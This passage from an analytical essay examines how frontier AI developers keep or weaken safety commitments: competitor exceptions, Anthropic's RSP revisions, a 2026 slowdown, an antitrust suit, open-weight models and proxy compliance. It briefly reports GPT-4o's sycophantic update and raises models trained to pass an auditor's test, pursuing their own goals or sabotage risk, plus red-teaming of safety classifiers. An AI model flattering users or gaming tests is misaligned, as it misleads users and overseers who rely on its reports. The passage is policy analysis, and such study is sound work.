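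Such an exception is optional, and OpenAI would still have to decide that weaker safeguards added little risk. But the exception makes weakening them easier to defend. A company that cuts its safeguards while all its rivals keep theirs breaks a promise, but once a rival has gone first, the company can point to its advance warning and blame the rival.

The same kind of link can also raise standards. In the third situation in its appendix, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor that has a much better way of reducing a major risk, if Anthropic could adopt that method at a similar or lower cost. If all six developers made this promise and one found such a way to go from 8 to 9, the other five would try to match it. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy this promise.

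In practice, rivals' weaker safeguards probably lower Anthropic's standards more than rivals' stronger safeguards raise them. Anthropic will match only affordable improvements, and it doesn't promise to delay a model while it catches up. Evidence of weak safeguards is also easier to get. Anyone with an account can discover that a rival's new model answers dangerous questions, but finding out that a rival has excellent internal security usually requires the rival's help.

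Exceptions for competitors spare a developer the losses of adopting a practice alone. But unlike the mutual pledges in Han and colleagues' model, the AI companies' clauses include no punishment for cheating. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without also publishing more about their risks, which Anthropic did.

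### Missed promises at other companies

Some developers have let practices lapse without changing any policy. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would finish a revised version within three months, but it did not publish it until August.

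According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from May 2025, two larger companies seemed to be cutting corners that spring. Google DeepMind published no safety report on its flagship model for weeks, and its first report had few details. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days.

A company can test faster without testing less well, since it can automate much of the work. Publishing a report after millions of people have begun to use the model is harder to excuse, because one purpose of publishing is to let outsiders object in time. Neither company seems to have suffered much for either lapse.

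OpenAI did reverse a different mistake within days, an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then its standard model, agree enthusiastically with almost anything users told it. Shortly before the company withdrew the update, an employee boasted that it was the fastest they had ever shipped. Users could see the flattery and complained about it, but they could not see how long the safety tests had taken.

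### Normalization of deviance

When lapses go unpunished, people can come to regard them as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the term "normalization of deviance" for this in her study of the *Challenger* disaster. In Barkett and colleagues' account, hot gas had been eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters for years. Engineers recorded the damage openly, but each safe return seemed to be evidence that the shuttle could tolerate it. Meanwhile, the launch schedule kept slipping. Engineers at first had to show that a launch was safe, but by January 1986 those who wanted to wait had to show that it was unsafe.

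This can happen without anyone being reckless or dishonest. NASA's managers believed the launch was safe because their organisation had taught them to see the damage as acceptable. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators got used to dealing with small faults informally, until they faced a combination of faults that their improvised methods couldn't handle. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found the same tendencies in every industry.

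Organizations can drop safety practices for four reasons. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success looks like proof of safety. Warnings get lost between departments, and outside overseers gradually become too close to the people they oversee. Frontier AI developers are exposed to all four. They also lack the decades of accidents from which older industries learned their standards, so a company that wants to know whether its testing is adequate mostly compares itself with its rivals. If one rival publishes a safety report three weeks late without consequences, a two-week delay at the next company can seem acceptable.

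Anthropic has published an unusually good record of its own small lapses. In its review of the first year under the RSP, it reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The old version had also required tests to show that a model was a safe distance below a danger threshold. Some tests had not been designed to show this, and the new version dropped the numerical margin. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define its tests for the next safety level before building models that needed the current one. In May, the month it put its level 3 safeguards into effect, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

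Anthropic explained each change. It said that testing every three months had led to rushed work, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks that level 3 was meant to address. These reasons may well be good, since a company that never revised its first guesses about a new technology would be following rules it knew to be wrong. Anthropic also judged that none of the lapses had put anyone in much danger.

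But NASA's engineers also documented what they were doing and had reasons for accepting it. One way to tell learning from drift is to check whether the evidence supports the new standard or only excuses the old lapse. A test that is three days late is a reason to allow a few days' flexibility, not to double the interval. The complaint about rushed work is a better reason to double it. Another way is to check whether a company ever tightens a rule after falling short of it. In these examples, the rule moved towards what the company was already doing.

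### The slowdown of autumn 2026

In September 2026, seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed three steps, which he summarised in his November essay. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would work together to control the pace of development, and the United States would seek an AI safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it immediately committed to it.

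Other chief executives soon voiced support for slowing down, and Altman promised to bring in evaluators too. A company gives up very little by making such an endorsement. Companies kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9.

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones.

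The delay complicates both sides' arguments about the pause commitment. Anthropic never had to slow down under the policy that contained the commitment, but did so under a later policy that did not require it. This supports the view that a company's intentions can matter more than its written rules. It also weakens the claim that it is pointless for one company to slow down alone, since Anthropic evidently thought a short delay worthwhile. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. A six-week delay, with smaller-scale research continuing, probably does not meet that condition. Because the delay rests on the chief executive's judgement, he can also decide to end it. Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe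 that AI could not be built safely.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. One would expect a small effect if other developers carry on and Anthropic's own researchers keep working on smaller models. However, the forecast doesn't measure what Anthropic does with the time. If Anthropic uses it to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model, the delay could be valuable even if it didn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

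It is too early to say whether rivals will follow. Amazon released a new model, Ergo, the day after Amodei's announcement, though it had presumably already set the date. The companies in the White House Accord have promised audits but have not promised to delay any training. So far rivals have copied the cheaper parts of Anthropic's programme more readily than the expensive ones, much as they did with safety frameworks.

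### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal risk. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). US law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, because customers then pay more or get something worse. Each company may hold back its own product for its own reasons, even if it expects others to do the same. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that such a suit needs some sign of an agreement beyond similar behaviour by competitors.

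Judging by the public record, the subscribers' lawsuit looks hard to win. The companies kept releasing models after their leaders had called for a slowdown, which one would not expect if they had a working agreement. But even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, since lawyers may advise executives not to discuss training schedules with a rival. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

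The legally safest way for companies to slow down is therefore also the least effective. Anthropic can delay a model without consulting anyone, but this gains only two or three days. A coordinated delay would probably achieve more, but it would require the kind of discussion that the subscribers say was illegal. Public promises to match a rival's safeguards fall between the two. They let companies respond to one another without meeting, but if a company offers to delay on the condition that others do too, a plaintiff might describe the offer as an invitation to make an agreement.

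### Open-weight models

Even an agreement among all the leading companies would leave out developers that release their models for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

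If the leading companies all paused for six weeks and Moonshot kept its pace, a three-month lead over it would shrink to about seven weeks. The lead may shrink less than that, because developers that are behind learn a lot from the leaders' published research and their models' answers, so a pause could slow them too. But in a pause of three months or more, the leaders would risk losing the lead to companies that had not joined, and they would have to weigh that risk before agreeing.

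The gap also limits how long a promise with an exception for competitors can be relied on. Suppose a leading developer's model becomes able to help with a serious cyberattack, and the developer adds a strong filter. If an open model has the same ability seven months later and no comparable protection, a clause like OpenAI's could allow the developer to weaken its filter, so its commitment would be firm for only about seven months. The commitment would last longer if the open model's developer had removed the dangerous material before release, as Moonshot tried to do. How long the largest American companies keep their safeguards may therefore depend partly on choices made by developers in Beijing.

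## Can the wrong practice become locked in?

The same forces that keep developers using a good safety practice also keep them using a bad one. Suppose six developers all use the same weak test for biological risks. Each gets a benefit of 1 from the test itself, plus 1 for each other developer whose results it can compare with its own, for a total of 6. A better test gives a benefit of 4 by itself, plus the same 1 for each other user. A developer that switched alone would drop from 6 to 4, so each keeps the weak test, even though all six would get 9 if they switched together. A developer gains by switching only after at least two others have switched.

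A strong practice can do harm too, if it directs effort at the wrong problem or outlasts the conditions it suited. Some people at Anthropic came to think this had happened to their own safety framework.

### How rigid commitments distorted Anthropic's work

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, argues that earlier versions based their targets on what would make risk low, with too little regard for what staff could achieve. This worked when a target was hard but achievable. Classifiers against biological weapons, for example, required help from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. The next level seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers, which Karnofsky thought was impossible without a long pause. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope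 that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running, where aiming for a personal best produces a faster time than aiming for a world record.

The capability thresholds also put pressure on risk assessments. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required it to pause or slow down. This gave the company a strong reason to conclude that its models were less capable, or its safeguards closer to ready, than they were, and the evidence was often too ambiguous to settle the matter. Karnofsky says he felt this pressure but doesn't think it led Anthropic to any unreasonable decision.

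In security, the policy drew attention to the theft of model weights. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its network. At one megabyte a second, for instance, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte file. Karnofsky considers this work a reasonable bet, but worries that it took effort away from many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

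He also warns that staff who find a requirement unreasonable may try to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. Anthropic's employees disagreed about what their security standard meant. Some thought it required protection against theft by skilled colleagues with access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others thought it didn't, in which case the company probably met the standard without the new network limits. Anthropic adopted this second, easier reading in May 2025.

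This account comes from one insider who wanted the policy changed, and it is better evidence of pressure than of bad decisions. It still shows how a voluntary policy can become entrenched inside a company. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took effect a year later. Anthropic could have revised the policy at any time, but its staff worked that year under rules that one of the company's main advisers on the policy thought harmful.

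### Flexibility and motivated reasoning

Critics reply that a company with room to interpret its own rules will interpret them in its favour, and Karnofsky accepts that the concern is fair. Anthropic has replaced some of its old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public, non-binding goals on which it promises to grade itself. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, fears that the company will be able to excuse almost any risk by pointing to a more careless rival.

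One episode fits these worries. Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model crossed the threshold of being able to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy took effect without that threshold. The timing may be a coincidence, since the rewrite had begun long before and Anthropic had published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. But a company that wanted to avoid crossing a threshold would also have a reason to remove it.

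A more informative case came in the autumn. The new policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice their earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of this doubling. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, the combined gain was ninefold. Twice that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.

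In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR saw the confidential version of the report and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the study, concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it.

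On November 10 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, roughly the same finding would have required a pause unless Anthropic had much stronger security or used its exception for competitors. The new policy requires ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review. This supports Karnofsky's view that companies are more honest about risk when honesty has milder consequences for them. But Anthropic also had other reasons to be candid, because METR had published its review five days earlier and US law penalises companies that mislead investors.

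An admission that is easier to make also has less effect. Zinner notes that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models 20 days later (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), although its policy had not required it to.

### Proxy compliance

A weak standard can also survive because everyone visibly meets it. In Burnat and Davidson's procurement model, a supplier makes its AI system only as auditable as the buyer requires, and a buyer that can't easily switch suppliers does less monitoring. The model has one supplier and one buyer, who both know how dangerous the system is, and the supplier pays penalties only if there is evidence of harm.

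The supplier works to prevent harm only until further effort would cost more than it saves in expected penalties. Proxy compliance occurs when this is less effort than would be best for society. With the numbers in Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the supplier's effort is

*e* = 1 − exp(−*t* − *m*)/(1 + *m*) + *A*

Here *t* is the minimum auditability, *m* is the buyer's monitoring and *A* is the strength of independent audits. The chance of harm is 0.6 − *e*, or zero once *e* reaches 0.6.

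Suppose *t* is 0.2 and there are no independent audits. If the buyer can never switch, it doesn't monitor at all, *e* is 0.18, and the chance of harm is 42%. If switching costs nothing, the equations imply that the chance of harm is about 21%. The supplier meets the same minimum in both cases, so an outsider who checked only compliance would not notice that harm was about twice as likely in the first case.

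Burnat and Davidson's main result is that strong enough independent audits eliminate proxy compliance, no matter how hard it is to switch. In the example, raising *A* to 0.42 reduces the chance of harm to zero. Making it easier to switch helps but isn't enough by itself. The result depends on audits that are truly independent and can lead to penalties. Auditors and the companies they audit may both want to look rigorous, and hiring such an auditor can itself become a form of proxy compliance.

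Burnat and Davidson have no data, but they suggest ways to test their model, such as comparing industries that introduced procurement requirements at different times. They leave out competition between suppliers and the effects of reputation, both of which matter to frontier developers. The supplier in their model does prevent some harm, but real developers might do worse by training an AI model to pass the auditor's particular test without making it safer. Box-ticking under the payment card standard PCI DSS resembles proxy compliance, though a lack of skilled staff may explain much of it.

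### Do common standards protect incumbents?

Companies that already meet a standard may want to keep it because it burdens new competitors. Suppose audits and risk reports cost every developer $15 million a year. This is 0.03% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 15% for one that earns $100 million. The large company might therefore support the requirement even if the audits and reports did nothing for safety.

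Some compliance costs hardly vary with company size. The US Defense Department expected its cybersecurity certificate to cost small contractors almost as much as larger ones. There is also some evidence that regulation can concentrate a market. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. Within a week, the sites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, though it persisted in advertising.

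The evidence for frontier AI is much weaker. Burnat and Davidson cite a 2023 work by Engler for the claim that compliance costs can reinforce concentration, but their own model has only one supplier, so it can't test that claim. A company that can afford a frontier training run can probably afford $15 million for compliance. Delay may be a bigger obstacle, since a new developer with one product could run out of money while waiting for one of the few qualified auditors. But shared tests can help newcomers, who would otherwise have to write their own and persuade customers to trust the results.

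Legislators can also make obligations depend on a developer's size, as California did in Senate Bill 53. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary work and letting one safety analysis cover a whole category of models. But a small company can build a dangerous model. If it released the weights of a model that could help people make biological weapons, the harm could be as great as if a large company had released them.

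Basing obligations on capability deals with this problem, but a developer may then need expensive tests to find out whether the obligations apply. Giving every model a cheap test, and a full assessment only if it does well, would reduce the cost. Anthropic suggests something similar for automated research, where earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds would trigger less demanding safeguards. The objection that rules protect incumbents is therefore strongest when the rules cost every company the same regardless of how dangerous its models are, and much weaker when they apply only at the frontier, where most of the companies are incumbents.

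### Standards that can change

Developers and governments can try to make a safety practice hard to abandon but easy to improve. The table compares four ways of doing this.

| Design | What is hard to drop | What can change | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review dates | The duty to reconsider the rules | Any rule under review | Stability between reviews |
| Standards for outcomes | The result a developer must achieve | The method | Easy checking |
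| Versioned standards | The record of each change | The requirements | Comparability over time |
| Permanent disclosure and audit | Reports and outside access | The safeguards | A guaranteed minimum of protection |

Regular reviews give critics of a rule a chance to fix it, but a company under pressure can also use them to weaken it. If the reviewers can't agree, opponents can benefit from stalling if the rule then expires, as can supporters of a bad rule if it continues. A fixed schedule may also be too slow. If AI progress has doubled in speed, an annual review has to cover what used to be two years of change. In 2025 Anthropic tied one kind of review to events instead, promising to reconsider its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards.

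Outcome standards let developers replace a method when they find a better one. Anthropic recommends that developers present a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it doesn't list the safeguards they must use. It admits that people may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, so how demanding the standard is depends on who judges the argument.

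Narrower outcomes, such as the flaws found in a safeguard, are much easier to compare than the chance of a catastrophe is to estimate. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways past its classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, using an automated system. But Anthropic chose the goal and made the comparison itself.

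Versioning helps outsiders notice when a company changes its position, if someone compares the versions. Zinner did this with Anthropic's filings to investors. In October the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. But frequent changes make progress harder to follow. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A reader comparing it with the previous report has to work out whether the danger changed or only the thresholds did.

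Making disclosure and audit permanent may be the safest choice while nobody knows which safeguards will work best, but an audit's usefulness depends on its terms. Anthropic could veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report. A few weeks later, METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That right would be worth making permanent, because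 without it readers can't tell whether a developer has removed anything from an audit.

Disclosure also doesn't stop a company from describing an unacceptable risk and then taking it. Williams and Freund doubt that reporting such a risk would cause as much alarm as breaking a promise to pause. They suggest additional promises that don't commit a company to a particular technical method, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of highly capable models. Anthropic has already promised not to weaken its protections against chemical and biological weapons, though it may change them. Amodei's proposals for legislation include limits on the speed of AI development as well as assessment and audit.

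Auditors can become entrenched too. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic would struggle to answer an unreasonable reviewer in public, because the evidence would be secret. But a developer that can replace its reviewer at will can look for a lenient one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to approve Anthropic's reviewers should make this harder if the trust is willing to reject candidates, though Mowshowitz has little faith in it.
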